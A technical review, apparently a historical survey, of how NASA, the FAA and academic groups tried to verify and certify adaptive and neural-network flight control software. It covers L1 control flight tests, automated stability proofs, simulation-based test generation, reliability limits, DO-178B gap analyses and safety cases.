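A real design adds the adaptive term to a conventional controller that already provides most of the control, so its tracking errors would be much smaller. The trade-off is the same, though, and Tech Briefs describes ν as the setting that trades tracking performance for robustness. It reports that in simulations of many aircraft, the modified rule tracked commands significantly better than the standard one because it could learn much faster. The two more complex controllers flown on the F/A-18 used this term to damp their gains.

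The formulas assume that the unknown part of the aircraft's behaviour is linear and that the controls can cancel it. The approximation is poor in quiet flight because the gain changes quickly only while x is well away from zero.

### L1 control on a subscale airliner

L1 adaptive control also aims to allow fast learning without losing the margins. A model predicts how the aircraft should respond, and the software uses the difference between prediction and measurement to estimate the combined effect of damage and disturbances. It updates this estimate very fast, but a low-pass filter removes rapid changes before they reach the control surfaces. The speed of learning then depends mainly on the computer, and the margins depend on the filter.

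In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues present L1 adaptive control as a way to close some of the certification gaps. They designed a controller for NASA's Generic Transport Model, a remotely piloted jet 5.5% the size of an airliner, and chose its filters to tolerate at least 0.1 seconds of delay and a doubling of the gain. In a simulator, a pilot had to raise the angle of attack to 8 degrees within one second and hold it there while the software reduced the aircraft's natural stability in pitch.

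| Loss of natural stability | Conventional controller | L1 controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 50% | Rating 4 | Level 1 |
| 75% | Rating 5 | Level 1 |
| 100% | Level 3, close to uncontrollable | Rating 4, some oscillation |

These results favour L1 strongly, although Xargay and colleagues call them preliminary because the pilots had no practice and did not repeat the tasks.

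*Robustness Analysis of an L1 Adaptive Controller*, by Seiler, Dorobantu and Balas, reports that on the first flight, in September 2009, the elevator command began to oscillate at 1.4 to 2 cycles per second after the controller engaged. On paper, the design met NASA's requirement to tolerate 60 milliseconds of delay. But its designers had used a model in which the elevator actuators were twice as fast as the real ones and had no delay, when the real delay was 10 milliseconds. At two cycles per second, these two errors left about 25 milliseconds of lag out of the model. The control computer was on the ground, and the designers had also poorly modelled the delays in the radio network connecting it to the aircraft.

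A redesigned controller used corrected models and added direct damping of the pitch rate. It flew well in March and June 2010. The earlier margins were mathematically sound but came from a wrong model, so they did not apply to the actual aircraft.

Seiler and colleagues also found that the flown controller behaved almost like a linear one with constant gains in most flight conditions. Ordinary methods therefore apply, which made its margins much easier to analyse than those of the F-15 networks. L1 control, like Nguyen's rule with very fast learning, thus largely avoided the problem of changing gains instead of solving it. That may be better for certification, provided the simpler behaviour is enough to handle the damage.

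### Letting a computer search for the proof

In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) used software to search for proofs about a neural flight controller that resembled the F-15's Generation 2 design. The research institute SRI International did the work with partial NASA funding, and Jacklin supplied the aircraft and controller models.

Let e be the tracking error on one axis, z its accumulated total, and d the difference between the effect of the damage and the network's correction. Then

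e′ = −Pe − Iz + d,

where P and I are fixed gains. Tiwari chose a template for the Lyapunov function, V = e² + bz², and left b open. A program called QEPCAD then looked for a value of b that would make the proof work for every possible e, z and d. Limiting the search to one template makes it manageable, though a failed search does not show that no proof exists.

The simplest case is easy to check by hand. With b = I, the terms containing z cancel and

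V′ = −2Pe² + 2ed,

which is negative whenever e is larger in size than d/P. Tiwari obtained three results:

- If d² stays at or below 1, then e² always returns to 1 or less, though it may rise above 1 in between.
- With no limit on d, e² eventually falls to 0.05d² or less, at least in the limit of infinite time.
- The complete system, including the network's weights, is stable if both the damage and the network's basis functions stay constant.

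The first two results hold for any damage and any weights, which testing could not establish. But they depend on d, which depends on how well the network has learned. If the network's correction is badly wrong, the guaranteed bound on the error is large too. The third result does cover learning, but its assumption about the basis functions is very restrictive. These functions combine measurements such as pitch rate, so they change whenever the aircraft moves. Tiwari calls the assumption strong and says that weakening it remained a challenge.

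The published constants also need a small correction. They match gains of P = 5 and I = 10, but the listed gains are 4.95 and 12.25 for the roll axis and lower for the other axes. The proof still works if b equals I on each axis, but the factor of 0.05 holds only for roll. For yaw, it would have to be about 0.125.

Tiwari also analysed recursive least squares, a common method for estimating an aircraft's properties in flight, and found a case where it never learns. Suppose the two true parameters are 2 and −1, the estimates start at zero, and every measurement has inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. The true output is always zero, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The initial estimates also predict zero, so the error is zero and the algorithm never corrects them. With random variations of 0.1% in the inputs, estimates in one test were still 10% wrong after 10,000 updates. The data in Tiwari's own flight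 control model came close to this case. Multiplying the data by a large constant made the algorithm converge faster.

Such proofs can help after the design stage, because engineers can use the Lyapunov function to check the final software or monitor it in flight. The main obstacle was the size of the models. Tiwari reported that automatic tools sometimes could not handle models with only five variables, and the F-15's pitch network alone had seven inputs.

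### The gaps that remained in 2018

Ten years after Jacklin's paper, Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, based a list of five certification gaps on it:

1. Engineers lacked design requirements for adaptive control that they could verify.
2. Stability was still difficult to prove.
3. There were no standard high-fidelity simulations for comparing controllers.
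4. Tools for monitoring a controller in flight needed more work.
5. Nobody had an agreed certification plan.

Nguyen considered the lack of practical methods for analysing stability perhaps one of the biggest barriers. Standard Lyapunov theory still could not show how close a system was to instability, and some predictions based on it were too conservative to use. Nguyen listed bounded linear stability analysis, the Ames group's own method, among the techniques that were fundamentally difficult to apply. NASA had defined metrics for stability margin, transient response, steady-state error and control limits in 2009, but they still needed validation in simulation and flight.

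No adaptive flight control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace. Nguyen advised designers to use as few adaptive parameters as possible and to rely on existing certification methods wherever they could.

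## Searching for failures in simulation, 2002 to 2012

Simulation can include the noise, delays and nonlinear effects that stability proofs usually leave out. Under DO-178B, applicants get credit towards approval for tests in high-fidelity simulators as well as for flight tests. Simulation may be the only reasonable way to test a controller meant to save a damaged aircraft, because deliberately breaking a wing in flight would be too dangerous.

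### From a desktop model to the aircraft

NASA engineers usually tested a learning controller in a series of environments, each more realistic and generally more expensive than the last. Jacklin and colleagues describe six that come before flight:

| Test environment | What it adds | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | Control laws and a simple, usually linear, aircraft model | Low |
| Workstation | Nonlinear aerodynamics, sensor errors and actuator behaviour | Low to medium |
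| Dedicated simulator | A detailed model of one aircraft, with some of its hardware | Medium |
| Hardware in the loop | The actual flight computer and a cockpit | Medium to high |
| Aircraft in the loop | A real aircraft on the ground, with its actuators, wiring and sensor noise | Medium to high |
| Motion-based simulator | A moving cockpit that gives the pilot some of the physical cues of flight | High |

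The flight computer matters because computers differ in their numerical routines and error handling. To save money, Jacklin and colleagues recommend doing as much testing as possible with the simple model, then checking that it agrees with the detailed one. Sometimes the simple model can't agree. In a linear model, for example, an aircraft in steady flight remains in steady flight if the pilot does nothing, but a rudder stuck to one side keeps turning the aircraft.

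A Dryden report from December 2007 describes how engineers on the Hyper-X research vehicle used simulation results to choose hardware test cases.

An applicant who wants credit for a simulation has to show that it is accurate enough. Jacklin compares this to DO-178B's rules for software tools, which need their own approval. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (He, Lee and Davies, 2012) uses a simple example to show why this is difficult. A standard theory of thin wings predicts the lift of a Cessna 172's wing section very well up to an angle of attack of about 10 degrees. The real wing stalls somewhere between 15 and 20 degrees, but the theory predicts that lift keeps rising. For the X-31 research aircraft, the theory's lift curve is much too steep.

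An engineer who compared the theory only with Cessna data below 10 degrees would have no warning of the stall. The problem is worse for simulations of damaged aircraft, because engineers need them most where they have the least flight data. The F-15 simulator simulated a jammed stabilator well but overestimated the effect of the canard failures.

### Counting the runs

Even with a perfect simulator, engineers have to decide which cases to run. Jacklin describes the general practice of picking several values for each uncertain parameter, such as airspeed, altitude or weight, and simulating every combination. Three parameters with five values each need 5³, or 125, runs. (Jacklin's paper prints 243, which is 3⁵.) Ten parameters need 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, runs. If each run simulates 20 seconds of flight in real time, as it must with a pilot in the cockpit, the runs for ten parameters would take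 about 6.2 years. Using fewer values leaves large gaps between them, which Jacklin considers unacceptable for certification.

Jacklin calls this a Monte Carlo method, but the term usually means random testing. Random testing, which Zakrzewski proposed for problems too large for a grid, does not require more runs when parameters are added. If 1,000 random runs all succeed, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of cases fail. This makes random testing useful for finding common problems, but if one in 10,000 possible cases fails, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of missing every failure.

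Jacklin and colleagues describe NASA's Automated Neural Flight Controller Test tool, which could run either every combination or random ones. It scored each run against the engineer's criteria for failure and stored the results in a database. It could also use a genetic algorithm to create new test cases by combining and altering earlier ones.

### Following the slope towards instability

NASA's Langley Research Center searched more directly, using a tool called RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation). RASCLE connects to an existing simulation and looks for unstable regions in as few runs as possible. It works out which combination of parameter changes reduces stability fastest, so the search can move in that direction. Barron Associates documented version 2.0 in February 2002.

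Suppose a controller has a stability score of 10 and becomes unstable at zero. Each unit of extra delay lowers the score by 4 points, and each unit of error in the aircraft's weight lowers it by 3. The score falls fastest, by 5 points per unit of distance, when both increase together in the ratio 4 to 3. The controller then becomes unstable after 2 units, with an extra delay of 1.6 and a weight error of 1.2. Changing only the delay would take 2.5 units. To estimate the slope, the program needs one run at the starting point and one for each parameter, so with ten parameters each step takes 11 runs.

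This is far fewer than 9.8 million, but a search that follows the slope can miss a separate pocket of instability, just as training can settle in a local minimum. Starting from several points reduces this risk but does not remove it. The search also needs a measure that falls steadily as the controller approaches instability, and there was no agreed one for adaptive controllers. Jacklin's accounts of RASCLE include no trial results, so they do not show how many runs it saved in practice.

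Another Langley group, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, asked instead how much uncertainty a controller can tolerate. *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning* measures the largest set of uncertain parameter values for which the controller still meets all its requirements. For example, the simple delayed loop x′ = −kx(t − τ) is stable while kτ is positive and below π/2, or about 1.57. If the expected gain is 5 and the expected delay is 0.1 seconds, kτ is 0.5, and both could rise by 77% at once before the loop became unstable. This margin also covers every smaller increase, which no finite list of test runs can do. It comes from an exact formula, though, and no such formula exists for a simulated aircraft with a learning network.

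### Testing pairs and triples

Ames tried to reduce the number of tests by choosing test cases more carefully. In *Parametric Analysis of ANTARES Re-entry Guidance Algorithms Using Advanced Test Generation*, Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues reasoned that one or two parameters trigger most faults, and that faults requiring many specific settings at once are rarer. Their program therefore chose a small set of tests that included every possible pair or triple of settings.

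For three on/off settings, four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

The tests include all four combinations of any two settings. Exhaustive testing would need eight runs, and the difference grows quickly as settings are added. Twenty on/off settings have 1,048,576 combinations, but 11 tests cover every pair and 26 cover every triple. With 20 settings of ten values each, 216 tests cover every pair.

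The four tests above never switch on A, B and C together, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. According to Gundy-Burlet and colleagues, the evidence that such small sets catch most coding errors is anecdotal. Instability in a learning controller may also differ from a coding error, since it could require a heavy aircraft, fast learning, a long delay and an abrupt pilot input all at once. Parameters such as weight vary continuously, so the program divides them into ranges and picks one value at random from each. The tests can therefore miss a narrow band of failures inside a range.

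The group tried the method on a simulation of a capsule that returns from the Moon and skips off the atmosphere once before landing. They varied 24 to 61 parameters and also ran 1,000 random cases, widening the ranges to include failures. Two programs then sorted the results.

TAR3, a "treatment learner", looks for the smallest restriction on the inputs that most improves the outcome. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues labelled the 25% of runs that landed nearest the target as "best". TAR3 found that restricting two of the 24 parameters, one to about the lowest third of its range and the other to the highest, raised the share of best runs from 25% to 82%. Engineers can also reverse the scoring to find the ranges that produce the worst runs.

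The other program came from AutoBayes, an Ames tool that writes data analysis software from a statistical description. The program grouped similar runs into six clusters without being told which runs were good. The runs in one cluster, about 28% of the total, landed almost exactly on target.

Plotting the two parameters TAR3 had picked, with the clusters in colour, showed that the good landings lay along a diagonal band. TAR3 describes regions as boxes, like the simple rules extracted from DCS networks, and its best box covered only part of the band. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues argue that TAR3 was still worth using, because without it an analyst would not have known which plot to look at. With 24 parameters there are 276 possible pairs. This is a reasonable defence of TAR3 as a guide for people, but an engineer shouldn't use its boxes as the boundary of safe operation. The label "best" is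 also relative, so a quarter of the runs would have received it even if every capsule had landed far from its target.

The re-entry software did not contain a learning network. In *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*, Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues used the same methods to assess whether a small hovering spacecraft prototype, powered by scuba tanks, was ready to fly. The prototype, which did fly, apparently did not contain a learning network either. The paper's TAR3 table repeats the re-entry figures, so it adds no separate measure of how well the method works.

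### Predicting what the simulator would do

He and colleagues tested an adaptive controller, an early prototype of the F-15's Generation 2 design. They fitted a statistical emulator, which quickly predicts the simulator's output and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The emulator used Gaussian processes, which assume that similar settings give similar results.

With one completed run, the idea fits in a few lines. Suppose results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the run gave a result of 1. If the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is e^(−d²), the emulator predicts:

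| Distance from the tested setting | Predicted result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The emulator returns the known result at a tested setting and predicts the average, with wide uncertainty, at settings far from any tested one. An adaptive controller is harder to emulate because a small change in a setting can turn a stable flight into a crash. He and his colleagues therefore used a version that divides the settings into regions and fits a separate model to each.

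They varied the stick gains, controller gains, damping and learning speeds. Each run lasted up to 20 seconds and used the same altitude, speed and pilot input, a full movement one way and then the other on all three axes at once. Of 967 runs, 569 became unstable and 398 finished. The emulator learned from 867 runs and predicted the other 100:

| Actual result | Predicted failure | Predicted success |
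|---|---|---|
| 62 failures | 59 | 3 |
| 38 successes | 8 | 30 |

A model trained only on failed runs predicted the moment of failure with an average error of 33.9 time steps, or about a third of a second. A single model for all the runs had an average error of 368.7 steps.

These results are good for a designer who wants to discard bad settings quickly, but much less useful as evidence of safety. With only 62 failures in the test, the true share of missed failures could plausibly be as high as 13%. The emulator also had plenty of failures to learn from because the prototype was poor. When He and colleagues divided the failures into three types, the emulator misclassified all five test cases of the rarest type, which had 66 training runs. A controller ready for certification would fail very rarely, so its failures would be even harder to learn.

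He and his colleagues left two important steps for later: finding the boundaries of the unsafe regions, and choosing each new run where it would reduce uncertainty most. They also planned to vary the pilot's input. Outside NASA, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) had already used optimisation to search for the worst combinations of pilot inputs and aircraft parameters for a fighter's flight control law. They found that leaving out uncertainty about the aircraft clearly changed the results. With a learning controller, the pilot's input both moves the aircraft and supplies the data for learning.

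### What a set of tests covers

DO-178B expects the applicant to explain why each test point is there and how the points together give adequate coverage. Code coverage is little help here, because it ignores the weights. (Measures that count active neurons came later, for deep networks.) Engineers had several other things they could try to cover:

| What to cover | How | What can still go wrong |
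|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A grid, random draws, or every pair or triple of ranges | A failure between test points, or one that needs more parameters |
| DCS cells | Tests in each cell's region and along its boundaries | The cells move as the network learns |
| Learned states | Tests with many different sets of weights | Far too many sets, and nobody knows which ones flight will produce |
| Flight histories | Sequences of manoeuvres and failures | A different order teaches the network something else |

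Testing every cell is feasible for a frozen network. The DCS network from the early 2003 flight had 22 cells and 70 links, so a tester could cover every cell and every linked pair in fewer than a hundred tests.

The learned states are much harder to cover. Even if the Generation 2 networks had only one weight for each of their 23 inputs, five values per weight would give about 12 quadrillion combinations. The number of possible histories also grows quickly, since ten manoeuvres can occur in 3,628,800 different orders.

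One proposal was to search the learned states with a model checker. In slides from 2006, Jacklin put the capacity of model checkers at about 10¹²⁰ states, far more than 12 quadrillion. But a model checker needs a finite list of states, so engineers must first reduce each continuous value to a few coarse steps. A checker that truncated weights to whole numbers would store both −0.15 and −0.5 as zero, yet the difference between those two values in one F-15 roll weight separated a distorted roll response from a normal one. Jacklin warns that a search is exhaustive only as far as the approximation holds.

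Jacklin also suggested testing the learning algorithm by itself, on an invented aircraft model with one known correct set of weights. Testers could then add noise and see whether the algorithm still found those weights. This checks the learning directly, whereas a test of the whole controller might pass with the wrong weights. The method does not work for a network with so many weights that several sets fit equally well, and a pass shows only that the algorithm can learn under the conditions tested.

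### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose engineers skip all these measures of coverage and simply fly until they have enough evidence. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, they need a test so long that a system failing at that rate would survive it only 5% of the time:

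T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 10,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking, correcting the software would mean starting again. *Design for Validation* states a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Testing to that standard would take about 30 billion hours, and the paper concludes that engineers must add analysis to testing.

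At Langley, Butler and Finelli considered ways to reduce testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures found and corrected during testing, still need too much testing. Butler and Finelli also reject statistical testing for fault-tolerant software, although redundancy appears to reduce the testing needed. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, and testers could check each program in about 300,000 hours. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

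Faster simulation does not solve the problem either. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could complete three billion simulated hours in 125 days. But the result would apply to the real aircraft only if the simulated flights contained gusts, faults and pilot inputs as often as real ones do, and if the simulator missed fewer than one fatal failure in a billion hours. Checking those conditions would require the flight hours that the simulation was meant to replace.

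## Certification gap analyses, 2004 to 2009

NASA could clear the F-15 networks for research flights on its own authority, but a learning controller on an airliner would need FAA approval. In 2004 ten researchers, including Jacklin and Schumann from Ames, Bosworth from Dryden and Kelly Hayhurst from Langley, published *Verification, Validation, and Certification Challenges for Adaptive Flight-Critical Control System Software*. Over the next few years, civil certification became a regular subject of NASA's work on learning controllers.

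In 2005 Jacklin and colleagues explained why learning controllers are hard to certify. Applicants must document their V&V, and the software in service must behave as it did during those tests. A learning controller keeps changing after testing, and DO-178B gave no explicit guidance on that. In 2006 Jacklin noted that FAA regulations still did not address adaptive systems. Jacklin wanted guides for verifying learning systems to help shape DO-178C, which was then in development.

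Much of an adaptive flight control system does not learn. A supervisory program uses yes-or-no conditions to decide which controller runs and when, and existing tools can check this logic. For example, Rockwell Collins used a model checker to verify the mode logic of a flight guidance system for business and regional jets in less than an hour. Jacklin and colleagues thought the real difficulty was showing that the learning is stable and reaches a repeatable answer quickly enough.

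In its technical plan for the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control (IRAC) project, NASA acknowledged that this research could reach the national airspace only if engineers could verify and validate it. Research flights do not provide most of the evidence needed. Jacklin explains that a research team restricts the flight conditions, the hardware and the kinds of adaptation to demonstrate a concept fairly quickly. This leaves later developers to build a certifiable system.

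### Twenty-five topics and six gaps

In 2008 Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 topics, most of them documents that an applicant must supply. The question for each was whether an adaptive controller made it harder than a conventional one did. For 19 topics, including source code, coding standards and configuration management, the answer was no. The other six were harder:

| Topic | Why it is harder |
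|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Engineers have no accepted equivalent of gain and phase margins |
| Software requirements | Engineers know only roughly what the controller should do, so they struggle to write testable requirements |
| Verification plan | No procedure reliably shows that the controller learns the right thing fast enough |
| Test cases and procedures | Testers may not know the correct weights, and several sets may fit |
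| Life-cycle data | Developers tune by trial and error and rarely record what failed |
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | It depends on the first four topics, and nobody has an approved example |

The performance requirements include basic decisions, such as whether the adaptive software is always active or runs only when the pilot switches it on. Software that the pilot switches on might be certifiable at a lower safety level, as a pilot's aid. Jacklin's example is the wing-leveling button on a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus aircraft, which can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch but is certified as part of the autopilot. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a controller that saves a damaged aircraft has to act quickly and with much more authority.

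Mistakes in software requirements are expensive because developers often find them only during validation and then have to repeat the design, verification and integration. The usual mistake with a conventional controller is to leave out an important operating condition, but with an adaptive controller, engineers may not be able to state the requirement precisely.

The verification plan is the central gap, because an adaptive controller is much like any other apart from its learning. Jacklin considers a neuron with six weighted inputs. To find its weights, the learning algorithm needs the correct output for at least six independent sets of inputs, but inputs are often related, as when two accelerometers on a wing measure the same motion.

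For example, suppose a neuron adds two weighted sensor inputs, both sensors normally read the same value x, and the correct output is 0.5x. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 fit perfectly, but so do 5 and −4.5. As long as the sensors agree, testing the output cannot distinguish the two sets. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the first set gives 0.3x and the second gives 5x. Because more than one set of weights fits, a tester cannot use "the weights must be within 1% of their correct values" as the pass criterion.

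Some of Jacklin's 19 favourable verdicts seem too generous. In the table, Jacklin describes a safety assessment, which lists every way the software can fail, as more complex but no harder for an adaptive system. Yet Jacklin also wants the verification plan to evaluate all failure modes of the learning algorithm, which requires identifying them first. Similarly, the verification results are only as reliable as the test cases, which Jacklin counts as a gap. The six gaps are best treated as a minimum, and Jacklin says that nobody could know whether the list was complete until an adaptive system had been certified.

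### Tests that come before the code

Jacklin reads DO-178B as requiring developers to define their tests, including unit tests, before they write any code. For each test, they must state the conditions, the steps and the criteria for passing. This stops them from choosing tests that suit the finished program.

Control engineers usually work in a different order, even on conventional controllers. They analyse a design, move straight to desktop simulation, and try fixes until something works. Then they document only the final version and lose the record of what failed. Jacklin considers the problem significantly worse for adaptive controllers because they are more complex and engineers have to find their learning speeds by trial and error.

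Records of failed settings would be useful to a certifier. If an engineer tries 40 learning rates and documents only the one that worked, a reviewer cannot tell whether a slightly higher rate would have been harmless or would have crashed the aircraft. He et al. kept the unstable runs of their F-15 prototype and used them to predict which settings would fail.

Jacklin accepts that a research programme cannot write its tests first, because part of its purpose is to discover what to test. A commercial developer would need to get that knowledge from earlier programmes, and Jacklin hopes IRAC will supply it.

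Another gap concerns redundancy. Jacklin notes that DO-178B favours having two systems calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learning controllers can disagree even when both are working correctly. Suppose damage requires a correction of 10 units, and each controller approaches it exponentially, one with a time constant of one second and the other with two. After one second their corrections are 6.3 and 3.9. A comparison that allows a difference of 1 would report a fault, even though both controllers will eventually reach 10.

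Jacklin saw two ways to deal with controllers that cannot be proved reliable in every condition. Engineers can give the adaptive controller less to do, which makes its requirements and tests more specific, or they can add monitors such as the Confidence Tool. The F/A-18 team took the first approach with its simple controllers.

### If the network stops learning before flight

Jacklin's verdicts concern controllers that learn in flight. For a pretrained network, the following verdicts are inferences from the reasons Jacklin gives and from the earlier work on fixed networks:

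| Topic | Likely verdict for a pretrained network |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Easier, because engineers can set error limits and measure margins on a controller that no longer changes |
| Software requirements | Still harder than for ordinary code, because the training data supply part of the specification |
| Verification plan | Much easier for a small network, because engineers can check the finished function |
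| Test cases and procedures | Easier, because testers can calculate the expected outputs |
| Life-cycle data | Still harder, because the record must cover training data and failed training runs |
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | Somewhat easier, but with few precedents |

The verification plan improves most, because Zakrzewski's error bounds cover every input to a small fixed network. Developers can also set aside the test data and define the permitted errors before training begins, which fits the rule about writing tests first.

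Freezing the weights improves the software requirements least, because it does not correct mistakes in the training data, such as the wrong engine nozzles in 1999.

### The argument that existing methods are enough

V. Santhanam of Boeing in Wichita, who was associated with the company's compiler for safety-critical software, took a different view in a July 2005 talk at a NASA and FAA software conference in Norfolk, Virginia, called "Can Adaptive Flight Control Software be Certified to DO-178B Level A?" Jacklin cites the talk for the argument that developers can satisfy every DO-178B guideline with the methods they already use for other software. Jacklin and colleagues also credit Santhanam with pointing out that adaptive software is deterministic if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs.

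The small neuron that learns in flight strongly supports this argument. Its starting weights, inputs and desired output determine its weights and output after each learning step. Nothing in its code is random or hidden, so "non-deterministic" is a poor description of it. An applicant can write the learning rule as a requirement, trace each line of code to it and test for the exact resulting values. The program has few branches, so even MC/DC is easy to achieve.

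Jacklin accepted most of this in 2006, describing the learning environment rather than the controller as non-deterministic. The remaining practical concern was a restart in flight from untested starting conditions.

In 2008 Jacklin argued that applicants can write documents setting out requirements, performance limits and V&V methods for an adaptive controller, but that DO-178B has no measure of whether those documents are adequate. He also noted that the officials who must judge them had no approved adaptive controller to compare them with.

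The FAA cared about consistency between officials for ordinary software too. Dickstein reports in *News from the Hill* that standardisation across the FAA's certification service was one of the main influences on the five-year software plan the agency announced at the 2005 conference. With no precedent to follow, two offices could easily reach different decisions about the same learning controller.

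Jacklin's answer shows that an applicant could meet every guideline and still fail to convince the FAA, though it doesn't show that Santhanam was wrong. If the lack of a precedent were the only obstacle, one successful application might remove it, but other researchers thought the problem was more fundamental.

### Correct code that runs unexamined rules

The US Air Force paid researchers at the University of York to study safety cases for adaptive avionics and prepare reports for NASA. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes a network's "engine", the deterministic program that does the calculations, from the rules the network has learned. The engine could meet DO-178B at Level A, but without evidence about the learned rules,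 nobody would know what the controller would do.

The well-trained and badly trained neurons in the rudder example run on the same code, so approving the code would cover both. Alexander and colleagues therefore suggest defining adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. That definition is unusually broad and could include a pretrained network.

They expect pretrained networks to be easier to certify. If all learning happens during development, certification only requires validating the finished controller and verifying its implementation in the usual way. But such a controller can handle only the kinds of damage its developers anticipated, and cases in between.

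Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, traced the problem to the way certification divides the work. Safety engineers first analyse an informal description of the system for hazards. Developers then use DO-178B to show that the code matches the description exactly, so that it introduces no new hazards. Rushby summarised this as "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety". If the system will learn some of its behaviour in flight, the description is incomplete, and showing that the code matches it proves much less. Rushby therefore thought it unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way to implement software, and proposed analysing whether the implementation itself preserves safety.

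*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) proposed safety cases as an alternative means of compliance with the FAA's rules. British standards for air traffic management and defence already used them. A standard such as DO-178B specifies the evidence but leaves the claims and the reasoning implicit. Rushby asks, for example, whether MC/DC is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. A safety case would have to state which, and independent assessors could then challenge the answer. NASA funded the research as a three-year IRAC project that began in January 2008.

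### What the argument would have to show

Alexander and colleagues outline what a safety case might claim. One version says that the adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one, and needs evidence for four points:

1. In normal flight, the two controllers behave alike, closely enough that flying qualities do not suffer.
2. They also behave alike in abnormal conditions that the conventional controller can handle.
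3. The adaptive controller is safe in some conditions where the conventional one is not.
4. The features that provide this extra protection cannot increase the risk in the conditions covered by the first two points.

The F-15 flights suggest how demanding the second point is. With the stabilator jammed 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B found the aircraft manageable without the network's learning, and the network made the problem worse.

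Alexander and colleagues also recommend basing safety limits on the aircraft's motion, because limits on individual actuators could prevent an adaptive controller from saving a damaged aircraft. They say they lack the expertise to judge how practical this is. The F-15 simulations suggest that motion limits alone are not enough. The motion monitor reacted too late to a runaway command, so the engineers also had to limit the network's commands.

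### Deciding when adaptation may start

If the adaptive controller runs all the time, Rushby wants strong evidence that it is safe with any values it might learn, so that learning affects only performance. Tiwari tried to provide this evidence with automated proofs. If the controller starts only when the aircraft would otherwise be lost, it may need less evidence, but the switch that activates it becomes critical.

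Rushby illustrates the danger with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went out of control in May 1997. Its software treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their displays while they were trying to recover.

Rushby also gives a formula for the risk of such a switch. In simplified form it is

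risk ≤ f·c₁·m + (1 − f)·c₂·p,

where f is the proportion of flights that need adaptation, m is the chance that it does not start when needed, and p is the probability that the monitor has any flaw that could start it wrongly. The costs of these two mistakes are c₁ and c₂.

Suppose one flight in ten million needs adaptation, the system misses 1% of those cases, and each missed case or false activation destroys one aircraft. Missed cases then destroy 10⁻⁹ aircraft per flight. If p, the probability of false activation on a flight that doesn't need adaptation, is one in a million, false activations destroy about 10⁻⁶ aircraft per flight, a thousand times more, because adaptation should stay off on nearly every flight.

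To make p small, Rushby suggested simple monitors that engineers generate and check with formal logic. Rushby argues that monitoring individual requirements would seldom reveal a situation like the one on an Airbus A340 in February 2005, which had a fuel emergency on its way to London and landed at Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier took control of the data bus, although it could not send data on it. The backup systems did not start because the computers had not both reported failure. A better monitor would check the assumptions behind the safety case, such as an assumption that the computer in charge can send its output.

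Monitors cannot check every assumption this way. Rushby notes that sensors cannot readily detect whether some assumptions hold, such as those about which faults can occur.

### Whether a safety case proves safety

Jacklin thought a safety case might supplement the usual certification plan once engineers had established good practices for adaptive controllers. But Jacklin described a safety case as essentially an argument that the developers had followed every best practice, and doubted that such an argument proved the system safe. Jacklin added that software that fulfils the spirit of DO-178B might also be unsafe.

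This doubt applies most strongly to safety cases that rely on the development process. Alexander and colleagues wanted evidence mainly about the controller's behaviour, supported by process evidence, but much of the behavioural evidence would have to come from the stability proofs, simulations and monitors whose limits Jacklin had described. A safety case organises this evidence and can show what is missing, but it does not improve the accuracy of the simulations.

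The York group found no existing safety cases for adaptive flight control, so it based its outline on first principles. It thought some of its proposals would probably not work in practice. Rushby warned that real safety cases are large and complex, so assessors may struggle to recognise a flawed one. John Knight of the University of Virginia had found flaws in several example safety cases. DO-178B, by contrast, at least sets a minimum standard.

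Rushby's remedy was to have software check the reasoning. In a small example, two computers perform the same calculation and a checker looks for differences between their outputs. The program would not accept the safety argument until it included three assumptions:

- If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If they receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If they receive the same input, it is the correct one.

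A reviewer could easily have overlooked one of these, which is an advantage over reading the argument by eye. The program can show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but engineers still have to find out whether two faulty computers could produce the same wrong answer. The example also contained no learning, and in 2009 Rushby listed a more clearly adaptive system as future work.

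## Langley and contractor studies, 2010 to 2018

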